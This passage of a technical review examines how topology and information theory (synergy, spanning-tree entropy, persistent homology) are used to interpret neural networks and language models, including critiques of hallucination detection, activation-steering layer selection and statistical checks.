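Riedl and Rosas try to rule out the other three parts when people work with AI. They look at questions the AI could not solve alone, where they assume its information is about zero, and find that people still did better with its help. But a wrong answer can contain information, for example when the AI correctly eliminates two of four options and then picks the wrong one.

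### Definitions, bias and pairs

Whether sources have synergy can depend on the definition used. Two sources that each hold a separate bit have one bit of synergy under minimum mutual information and none under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking results with a second one that could give a different answer. The agent experiment used two definitions, minimum mutual information and Williams and Beer's, but these give the same results for every example in the earlier table.

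Estimation errors also tend to create false synergy. Suppose a researcher has 500 samples of two sources with ten possible values each and a target with two, and all three are unrelated. By a standard approximation, simple counting makes each source appear to carry about 0.01 bits of information about the target. The pair has 100 possible combinations and appears to carry about 0.14 bits, nearly all of which would be counted as synergy. Riedl and Rosas recommend subtracting the value obtained from suitably shuffled data.

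Finally, measurements on pairs can miss information that only a larger group provides. If Y is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, any two of the bits provide no information about Y, but all three determine it, so a study of pairs would find no synergy. The evidence for a synergistic core comes entirely from pairs of heads, as Riedl and Rosas point out. The measured synergy is also about the heads' own next values, not the model's answer, so it doesn't meet their requirement that synergy be about an outcome that matters for the task.

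They also consider the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They agree that researchers should keep using those measures, and see the decomposition mainly as a way to describe what each one captures. This claim is more modest than the one in their title, and the evidence supports it better.

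## Using topology and information theory together

Barcodes and mutual information respond to different changes in a layer, so computing both can show what kind of change has happened. Suppose the four corners of the unit square are equally likely inputs, with label A on the bottom two and label B on the top two. A point's position then gives 1 bit of information about its label.

| Change | Finite zero-dimensional bars end at | Loop lives from | Information about the label |
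|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 1.414 | 1 bit |
| Stretch the square into a 1-by-3 rectangle | 1, 1, 3 | 3 to 3.162 | 1 bit |
| Give label B to only one corner | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 1.414 | 0.81 bits |
| Squash the height to 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001, 1 | practically no loop | 1 bit |
| Squash the height to 0 | 1 | no loop | 0 bits |

Stretching the square changes the barcode but not the information, while relabelling a corner does the opposite.

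Between the last two rows, the barcode hardly changes but the information drops from 1 bit to 0. Computing both the barcode and the information would have distinguished clustering from a real loss of information in the dispute over compression in tanh networks.

### Spanning trees as estimates of entropy

The firmest mathematical link between the two fields is the minimum spanning tree. Its edge lengths are the finite zero-dimensional bars, and they also provide an estimate of Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's. For points with probability density p, the Rényi entropy of order α is

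H_α = [1/(1 − α)] ln ∫ p(x)^α dx

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy of a continuous variable. To estimate it from N independent points in d dimensions, choose a power γ between 0 and d, raise each edge length of the tree to that power, and add up the results to get L_γ. Then

Ĥ_α = [1/(1 − α)] × [ln(L_γ / N^α) − ln β], where α = (d − γ)/d

The constant β depends only on d and γ, and one can find it by simulating evenly scattered points.

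The formula works because points lie closer together where the density is higher. In a region of density p, neighbours are roughly (Np)^(−1/d) apart, and there are about Np edges per unit of volume, so they contribute about Np × (Np)^(−γ/d) = (Np)^α. Integrating over the whole space gives N^α ∫ p^α dx, apart from the constant β.

Doubling every distance is a quick check of the estimate. It multiplies L_γ by 2^γ, so the estimate rises by γ ln 2 / (1 − α), which equals d ln 2 because 1 − α = γ/d. The true entropy also rises by d ln 2, because the points now fill 2^d times the volume.

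With γ = 1, L is the total length of the finite zero-dimensional bars, and the formula becomes

Ĥ = d ln L − (d − 1) ln N − d ln β

So total zero-dimensional persistence is also an entropy estimate, given the number of points and the dimension. It differs from persistent entropy, which does not change when all distances double. It also lacks the invariance of mutual information, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units.

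The estimated entropy depends heavily on the dimension. If a layer's tree shrinks from length 60 to length 30 with the same number of points, the estimate falls by 2 bits in two dimensions and by 20 bits in twenty. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, explain that the data alone cannot settle the dimension, because a sufficiently winding curve can pass through every point of any finite cloud. They also found that dimension estimates can be very sensitive to the settings, and that settings tuned on benchmark data often overfit.

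### Two uses of tree length

Eggels and Crommelin (2019), in *Efficient estimation of divergence-based sensitivity indices with Gaussian process surrogates*, use the tree to measure how strongly a model's output depends on one input. Suppose both variables are on scales where their values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are independent, N pairs of values scatter over the unit square, and their tree has a length of about β√N. If they are related, the pairs crowd together and the tree is shorter. The index is

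2 − 2L / (β√N)

For 1,000 independent pairs, the tree is about 20 units long and the index is close to zero. If the output is an exact copy of the input, the points lie on the diagonal, the tree is about 1.41 units long, and the index is about 1.9.

In a test on 1,000 unrelated pairs, the index averaged around zero, as it should, but varied more than an estimate based on smoothed densities. The index could serve as an attribution score for AI models, but the experiments used standard test functions instead. It is based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, so its values are not in bits.

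Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025), in *T-REGS*, apply tree length directly to AI models. They train image models to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. A model could do this simply by giving every picture the same activation, so T-REGS also rewards a longer spanning tree. At each training step, this reward pushes apart the two activations joined by each tree edge. A penalty keeps the activations near a sphere of radius 1, because the tree could otherwise grow without limit.

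For large samples, the tree is longest when the points are evenly spread, which matches the entropy formula. For a batch of at most d + 1 points, it is longest when all the points are equally far apart. Training only has to lengthen the tree, so it doesn't need the entropy's value and avoids the problem of estimating dimension. Although this method improves a representation during training, it does not explain the representation.

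### Does a longer tree mean a more novel answer?

Bazarova and colleagues use the entropy formula to interpret the score of TOHA, their hallucination detector. The score (before dividing by the number of answer tokens) is the smallest total length of edges that attaches every answer token to the prompt. Their argument is as follows:

1. Adding the prompt's own spanning tree to these edges connects all the tokens.
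2. The score is therefore at least L(prompt and answer) − L(prompt), the growth in tree length when the answer joins the prompt.
3. Tree length estimates entropy, so a higher score indicates an answer that is more novel relative to the prompt.

The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow from the inequality, which shows that large growth forces a high score, not the converse. If a prompt has two tokens 0.9 apart, an answer token 0.6 from both gives a score of 0.6, and the tree grows only from 0.9 to 1.2. An answer token 0.6 from one and 0.9 from the other gives the same score, but the tree grows to 1.5.

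A longer tree does not always mean higher entropy either, because the formula also subtracts (d − 1) ln N. For example, if a prompt of 100 tokens has a tree of length 80, and an answer of 20 tokens lengthens the tree to 90, the estimated entropy rises by 0.05 nats if d is 2 but falls by 0.46 nats if d is 10.

An attention graph also has no clear value of d. The entropy formula assumes independent points with ordinary Euclidean distances, but TOHA uses 1 minus the attention weight as the distance. If token B attends to A with weight 0.9, and C attends to B with weight 0.9 and to A with weight 0.05, the distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95. No three points in Euclidean space can have these distances, because going from A to C through B would cover only 0.2, far less than the direct distance of 0.95. Bazarova and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is a non-metric space. The novelty interpretation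 is therefore an analogy, although the detector's measured accuracy does not depend on it.

### Distances made of information

Another way to combine the tools is to treat neurons as points and define the distance between them as

d(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

This quantity, called the variation of information, is zero when each neuron's value determines the other's. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so one can build a Vietoris-Rips filtration from it.

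For example, let a, b, c and d be independent fair bits, and let four neurons hold the pairs (a,b), (b,c), (c,d) and (d,a). Neighbouring neurons share one bit, so each leaves 1 bit of the other unknown, and their distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Opposite neurons share no bits, so their distance is 4. The barcode has a loop that lasts from distance 2 to distance 4. This loop reflects information shared around a ring, with no bit common to all four neurons.

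Unlike the Euclidean barcode, this one has the advantage of staying the same when a neuron's values are multiplied by three, because the conditional entropies don't change. But if every neuron gives each image a different value, all the distances are zero. The method therefore needs binned values, and its results depend on the bin width, as is usual with binning.

The distance also misses synergy, because it compares only two neurons at a time. For three independent fair bits, every pairwise distance is 2 bits. If the third bit is instead the exclusive-or of the first two, the distances are still 2 bits, so the barcode is the same.

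No published study appears to have applied this distance to an AI model's neurons. *Functional Network* (2022) comes closest. It links neurons whose activity is statistically related, then counts pieces and loops as the strength required for a link varies. The counts distinguished networks trained in different ways and were stable across random starts. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, formed several groups of neurons that encoded similar features. For simulated and biological neurons, *Topological exploration of artificial neuronal network dynamics* (2018) reports that the few earlier studies applying persistent homology to electrical spikes all used correlation as the distance.

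### Persistent homology on synergy and redundancy

Detecting synergy requires a number for each group of three or more variables. One option is O-information, which for three variables is

O = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₃) + I(X₂;X₃) − [H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁,X₂,X₃)]

The part in square brackets is the total correlation, which measures how far the three variables are from being independent. Three copies of a fair bit give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and two independent bits with their exclusive-or give 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The result is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

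In *Topological Uncertainty and Higher-Order Interactions in Spatial Networks*, Pomarico, Fania and colleagues (2026) combine O-information with persistent homology. They connect neighbouring places on a map into triangles, calculate the O-information of each triangle, and add the triangles to a simplicial complex according to the magnitude of that value. They interpret long-lived features as stable environmental patterns and short-lived ones as uncertain. Their data cover air pollution across Italy and natural hazards in two parts of Apulia.

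Applying this to a language model would require decisions that a map does not. Attention heads have no geographical neighbours, and a thousand heads form about 166 million triples. A filtration also cannot include a triangle before its edges. In the exclusive-or example, the triangle has one bit of synergy but its edges have no mutual information, so adding the strongest relationships first would break this rule. One solution is to add the edges at the same time as the triangle, but then the point at which an edge is added no longer shows how strongly that pair is related.

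Synergy may also be too common to be worth noting by itself. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) reports that about 63% of the space of possible systems it examines has negative O-information, and that synergy is the norm in large systems. An analysis of attention heads would therefore need to compare its results with those of suitable random systems.

### A theory in which entropy comes from homology

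Baudot, Tapia and colleagues (2019), in *Topological Information Data Analysis*, use "topological" in a different sense. Their method does not measure the shape of a point cloud. It starts from the algebra of how random variables combine, and from the chain rule

H(Y,Z) = H(Y) + H(Z|Y)

In algebraic topology, an equation of this form defines a cocycle, one of the objects from which mathematicians build cohomology, the counterpart of homology. Baudot and Bennequin had earlier shown that entropy is, in general, the only function that generates the first level of this cohomology, so on this account entropy has a topological origin.

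The practical method calculates a higher mutual information for every group of variables by alternately adding and subtracting entropies. For three variables,

I₃ = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁,X₂) − H(X₁,X₃) − H(X₂,X₃) + H(X₁,X₂,X₃)

This equals the O-information of three variables. Baudot and colleagues proved that a set of variables is independent exactly when these quantities are zero for every group of two or more.

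Baudot and colleagues applied the method to the activity of 41 genes in 111 dopamine-producing neurons and 37 other neurons, and it identified biologically relevant cell types with few errors. Small samples limit how large the groups of genes can be. With eight levels of activity per gene, three genes already have 512 possible combinations, compared with 148 cells. The researchers used shuffled data to test whether the dependences were real. They did not apply the method to AI models.

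### Direct comparisons of the two tools

In *The topology of synergy*, Varley, Mediano and colleagues (2025) compared O-information with topology on known shapes. They sampled 10,000 points from each shape and used the three coordinates as the variables. They then rotated the points to align the axes with the principal components. The table adds the shapes' Betti numbers.

| Shape | Betti numbers | O-information before rotation (nats) | After rotation (nats) |
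|---|---|---|---|
| Line | (1, 0, 0) | 7.70 | 0 |
| Flat plane | (1, 0, 0) | −2.82 | 0 |
| Solid ball | (1, 0, 0) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Hollow sphere | (1, 0, 1) | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Hollow torus | (1, 2, 1) | −1.55 | −1.10 |
| Solid torus | (1, 1, 0) | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| Trefoil knot | (1, 1, 0) | 3.25 | 1.89 |

Rotating a shape mixes its coordinates, which can change its O-information but not its topology. In neural networks, the measured synergy between neurons can therefore depend on the choice of axes. The knot and the solid torus have the same Betti numbers, but their O-information differs clearly.

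Varley and colleagues attribute synergy that survives rotation to cavities, but the thin, curved surface around a cavity seems to matter more than the empty space inside. Comparing a hollow sphere with a solid ball can't separate the two explanations, because the ball lacks both the cavity and the thin surface. Half of a hollow sphere is an open bowl with no cavity, yet it also has strong synergy that no rotation removes, because any two of its coordinates almost determine the third. The exact O-information of such a surface is infinite, so the measured values also depend on the number of points.

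Varley and colleagues also analysed brain scans from one person and repeated the analysis on a second. Among groups of three brain regions where synergy dominated, normalised O-information had a correlation of −0.65 with how long cavities lasted, so more synergy went with longer-lived cavities. After rotation, the correlation was only −0.12. Flatness could explain part of the original relationship, since points concentrated along a line leave less room for cavities and also have more redundancy. The researchers describe their results as correlational and offer no proof of a general link.

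A larger comparison shows that neither tool is best for every purpose. *Charting Higher-Order Models of Brain Function Beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Santoro, Neri and colleagues, 2026) computed ten measures from brain scans of 100 people. The measures fell into three groups, based on redundancy, synergy and topology. One topological measure, which tracks triangles of brain regions, fell into the redundancy group. A redundancy measure was best at recognising the same person in a second scan, and ordinary correlation between pairs of regions was among the best at identifying what task a person was doing. For relating scans to behaviour, the triangle measure captured about 80% of the shared variation, while ordinary correlation captured 40–50%.

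There seems to be no comparable study of an AI model. The closest is by Bazarova and colleagues, who compared how well entropy and barcode features of attention detect hallucinations, but not what those features reveal about the model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between attention heads, but nobody appears to have tested whether barcodes of the same heads' activity would identify the same heads as important, or whether simple correlations would work just as well.

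## Checking whether a measurement explains the model

A barcode or an information estimate can differ between two groups of inputs by chance, because of how the dataset was built, or because of a property much simpler than shape. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each catches an error that the earlier ones can miss.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test guards against mistaking a chance difference for a real one. Choose a statistic T that compares the two groups, such as the bottleneck distance between their barcodes, and calculate it with the real labels. Then reassign the labels at random, recalculate T, and repeat this B times. The p-value is

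p = (1 + number of shuffles in which T is at least as large as the real value) / (B + 1)

The added 1 stands for the real labelling, so p is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with clean prompts at 0, 1 and 2 and manipulated prompts at 10, 13 and 16. On a line, a minimum spanning tree is as long as the distance between the outermost points, so the two trees have lengths 2 and 6, and T is 4. There are 19 other ways to label three of the six points "clean", and 13 of them give a difference of at least 4, so p = (1 + 13)/(19 + 1) = 0.7. Although one tree is three times as long as the other, this is no evidence that the labels matter to tree length. If the test compares the group averages instead, only one other labelling gives a difference at least as large, the one that swaps the groups, so p = 0.1.

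Sekuloski and colleagues recommend this test for comparing familiar inputs with inputs unlike the training data. They describe the null hypothesis as equal homology, but a small p-value shows only that the two groups have different distributions. For example, the test can tell two rings apart if one is twice as wide as the other, even though both have the same Betti numbers.

They also suggest bootstrapping, which draws new samples with replacement, to estimate uncertainty. This causes a problem for barcodes because each resample omits about 37% of the points and repeats others. Repeated points are at distance zero from each other, so they add bars of length zero. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids these duplicates.

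The shuffling has to match how the data were produced. If every clean prompt has a manipulated version, labels should be swapped only within pairs. Testing 41 statistics at 32 layers means 1,312 tests, and about 66 of them would give p below 0.05 even if the groups did not differ. One remedy is to put the statistics on a common scale and compare the largest real value with the largest value in each shuffle.

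### Random points with the same spread

Even random points have loops, so the next step is to find out how much structure a cloud would have without any special arrangement. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations, find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and generate the same number of random points as

x = μ + Az

where z is a vector of independent numbers from a standard bell curve. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this doesn't require inverting Σ, so it works even with 250 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. After repeating it 99 times, one can use the same formula for p. If the longest loop in the real cloud is no longer than the longest loops in most of the random ones, the number of points and their covariance are enough to account for it.

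A second kind of random cloud comes from separately shuffling each neuron's values across the inputs. This keeps any outliers in single neurons but removes the relationships between neurons.

A cloud can differ clearly from random points and still reflect the dataset more than the model. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) took about 700 questions about a behaviour and appended "Yes" and "No" to each in turn. They then subtracted the activation for the answer that didn't match the behaviour from the activation for the one that did. In Llama 3 8B, removing the longest edge of the spanning tree split these difference vectors into two groups of 350, and the groups were the same at all 32 layers. The researchers attribute the split to whether the matching answer was "Yes" or "No", which depends on the question's wording.

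### A simpler measurement on the same data

Topological methods may also use a lot of computation to measure something simple. Neural persistence, for example, turned out to depend mostly on the variance of the weights.

For connected pieces, this is hard to avoid in high dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues consider N points spread evenly over a sphere of radius R. The squared distance between points x and y is 2R² − 2x·y. As the number of dimensions grows, the dot product becomes negligible compared with R², so every distance approaches √2 R. The total length of the finite zero-dimensional bars is then

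(N − 1) × √2 R

which contains no information about shape beyond the radius.

Clustering affects the length of the spanning tree and the average distance from the overall centre differently. In one of their examples, 40 points form either a single cluster of radius 1 or two clusters of that radius with centres 3 apart. Before any rescaling, the tree is only about 3% longer for the two clusters, but the average distance is 80% larger. If tree length predicts a model's behaviour and average distance does not, the topology has added information that average distance doesn't provide.

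A fair comparison gives both methods the same data, but Fay and colleagues compared sets of activations with single ones. *TIPS* has a subtler version of this problem. It summarises each question by seven topological numbers and uses them to detect questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary details. On the AmbigQA dataset, this scored an average of 78.6% across eight models, against 75.5% for a classifier that used seven neurons. (The score, macro-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight.) Both methods use seven features, but the topological ones are computed from the whole cloud of token activations, while the other classifier uses only seven neurons. Even so, the neurons did better in three of the eight models. A probe trained on the full average activation would be a fairer comparison.

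The three numbers that describe pieces also scored 78.6% on their own, so loops added nothing on this task. On a harder task with nine classes, loops raised the average from 36.5% to 39.4%.

Another missing comparison is with a classifier that uses only question length. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with a clearer version, which usually has extra words, such as a date. In the nine-class task, the classifier recognised essentially every question whose problem came from contradictory examples in the prompt, but only 27–33% of the well-posed questions. Prompts that include examples are probably longer too, so a classifier that only counted tokens might also do well on the contradictory-examples class.

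### Other distances, samples and estimators

A result can also depend on a single choice of settings. Nguyen and colleagues tried many topological scores for choosing which layers of a model to modify, with up to seven ways of measuring distance. For each model and behaviour, they compared the best combination of score and distance with an existing method. The best combination matched or beat the existing method in 29 of 30 cases, with an average gain of 4.0 percentage points.

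The researchers picked the best-performing settings after seeing the results, and they present the comparison as an upper bound. No score or distance was best throughout. Suppose twenty settings are all exactly as good as the existing method, and their measured results differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the twenty will still appear about 3.7 points better on average. Choosing the settings on one part of the data and reporting results on another removes this advantage.

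Repeating the analysis with half the inputs and with a second distance measure is also worthwhile. The bar lengths will change, but a claim such as "layer 20 is more clustered than layer 10" should hold. The equivalent for mutual information is to use a second estimator and check that both can recover a planted signal of known strength. Sekuloski and colleagues found few studies that systematically examined how the choice of distance measure affected the results. Studies using Mapper usually checked whether the main pattern stayed visible under other settings.

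### Changing the model

A pattern can pass all these checks and still be a by-product of the computation. Rotating every activation in a layer preserves the distances between them, and therefore the barcode, but it generally changes the output unless the next layer's weights are rotated to match. Conversely, rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the barcode without affecting the output. The barcode alone therefore doesn't determine the model's behaviour, and anyone who claims that shape matters has to predict how a specific change will affect the output.

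*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) describes one of the few experiments that changed a topological feature directly. In image classifiers, the small filters of the first layer often form a ring of edge detectors at every angle. In 2019, Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained networks on handwritten digits with the first-layer filters fixed to an ideal ring, fixed to random values, or free to learn. When tested on photographs of house numbers, the networks with the ideal ring were substantially more accurate than the others.

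Rabiza considers this some of the clearest evidence available, but notes that nobody tested the effect of removing a ring that a network had already learned. The ideal filters also differ from random ones in that they detect edges. Rearranging the pixels of every filter in the same way would preserve the ring but spoil the edge detectors. If accuracy then collapsed, the ring alone could not explain the improvement.

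### Choosing which layers to steer

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. The vector is often the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and activations for answers that don't. The effect depends heavily on which layer the vector is added to, and trying every combination of layers takes a long time.

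TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, chooses which layers to steer without testing them first. At each layer, it standardises the activations, computes the difference vector for each pair of answers, and measures the length of the minimum spanning tree of these vectors. It then steers the layers with the longest trees. A variant first scales every difference vector to length 1, so that only their directions matter.

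It isn't clear why long trees should be good. The more the individual differences vary, the less well their average represents them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score rises with this variation while a standard measure of class separation falls. The proof shows that the two can disagree, but it doesn't establish which one is right.

They tested five models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on six behaviours, such as conscientiousness. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour when steering one, two or three layers at once. LayerNavigator, an existing method, scores layers by how well the two kinds of answer separate and how consistently the differences point the same way.

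| How the layers were chosen | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| At random from the middle third | 77.5 | 81.2 |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 81.5 | 82.8 |

Both versions usually beat random layers, though the random choice used a single fixed seed. Against LayerNavigator, the standard version won seven of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost seven. The paper's ten reported wins are for the directions-only version, and most of that version's lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B. When steering one layer of that model, the directions-only version chose the last of the 36 layers for all six behaviours. Always steering the last layer would have given the same result, but the paper does not test that rule.

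A method that learns from trying every layer on 200 more labelled questions for each behaviour averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, but took about 16 minutes instead of 8. TopoSteer needs only the labelled pairs that already define the steering vector, so it is a reasonable shortcut when no other labelled examples are available. However, there is little evidence that it improves on other shortcuts.

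### Choosing examples to steer with

*TIPS* uses topology to choose the examples that define the steering vector, not the layer or the moment to steer. For each new question, it finds training questions with similar topological numbers. The steering vector is the average activation for those where the model had asked for clarification or declined to answer, minus the average for ambiguous ones it had answered directly. Asked when India conducted "the nuclear test at Pokhran", Llama-3.1-8B gave a date in 1974 without steering. With steering, it said that India had conducted several tests and asked which one the user meant.

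The researchers tested the method on questions that the models had handled badly, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the new responses. On AmbigQA, 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were acceptable with the method, compared with 42% with the comparison method. For Qwen3.5-9B, the shares were 35% and 3%. The 35% figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

Topology may not be the cause of these large gains. The comparison method used one vector for all questions and changed only seven neurons, while *TIPS* built a new vector for each question and changed every neuron. Choosing the examples at random, or by the similarity of their average activations, would show whether the topological numbers matter. The tests also left out questions that the models already handled well, so they do not show whether steering makes a model ask for unnecessary clarification.

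In both papers, the added vector changes the model's behaviour, and topology only helps to choose the vector or where to add it. Neither experiment deliberately changes the shape of the activations to see what happens.

### How often researchers run these checks

The scoping review by Sekuloski and colleagues, published in January 2026, gives an idea of common practice. They searched for work from January 2018 to August 2025 that applied topology to language models or to networks with comparable representations. Of the 451 records they found, 241 were duplicates, and 26 studies met the criteria. The researchers did not exclude studies for weak methods.

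About 42% of the 26 studies computed full persistent homology. More than four-fifths of those described or diagnosed a model's internal structure rather than explaining it to a user. Explanations for users came mainly from Mapper and from approximate methods, which take less computation and produce something a person can look at. Almost no study went beyond connected pieces and loops to cavities or higher-dimensional features.

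Formal hypothesis tests were rare, so the first and easiest check is often missing. The review recommends the permutation test but does not apply it to the published results, so it does not show how many of them would pass.

### Can a shape explain behaviour?

Suppose a topological feature passes every check. Philosophers still disagree about whether it can explain anything. Rabiza argues that it can, using four conditions from the philosopher Kostić. A system's having property F explains why it has property G if:

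1. The system has F, and F is topological.
2. The system has G, and G is an empirical fact, such as misclassifying an input.
3. If the system had a different topological property instead of F, G would be different too.
4. F answers the question of why the system has G.

The third condition rules out mere correlation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still will not prevent one. An intervention is the most direct way to show that the condition holds, though a mathematical proof can also show this.

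Rabiza's clearest example, from a 2014 essay by Olah, is a class of points in a disc surrounded by a second class in a ring. If every layer of a network has two tanh neurons, the network can stretch, bend or flatten the plane but cannot tear it, so the ring never opens to let the disc out and no straight line can separate the classes. With a third neuron, the network can lift the disc into an extra dimension. The explanation of why two neurons fail doesn't mention any particular weight, because no choice of weights would work. Rabiza goes too far in generalising that *n*-dimensional data always need *n* + 1 neurons in a hidden layer, since one neuron is enough to separate two discs that lie side by side.

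Most of the studies Rabiza examines do not meet the third condition, and he calls their accounts "candidate explanations". In 2020, for example, Corneanu and colleagues used barcodes built from correlations between neurons to predict the test accuracy of image classifiers, with errors of 4.6% to 8.45%. Such predictions could be useful when no test data are available, but nobody changed the barcodes to see whether accuracy would change too.

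He is more generous to a study of 10,000 randomly generated architectures, in which networks with a more varied mix of short and long paths were more accurate. He accepts this as an explanation because short paths are known to help training and long ones allow more processing. But the architectures ranged from 50 to 500 nodes, so network size could account for both the more varied paths and the higher accuracy.

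Some philosophers object that explaining a system means showing how its parts produce its behaviour. On their view, a topological summary is either part of such an account or not an explanation. This objection is a serious one for language models. If we found that false answers tend to produce short-lived loops in attention, we still would not know which heads went wrong, how they led to the error, or what would correct it. Rabiza also concedes that changing a topological feature usually changes many other properties, which makes the feature's own effect hard to isolate.

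He replies that leaving out the parts can be an advantage. In the disc-and-ring example, the reason for the failure is the same whatever the weights are, and a complete list of them would obscure it. In a model with billions of weights, a constraint on the whole may also be easier to establish than a full account of the parts. He accepts both kinds of explanation, as answers to different questions.

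That seems right, but it helps only where someone has established the constraint. For the disc and the ring, a proof shows that the constraint makes failure unavoidable. Work on language models so far has neither a comparable proof nor an experiment that changes the shape while holding everything else fixed, so the objection still applies to most of it.
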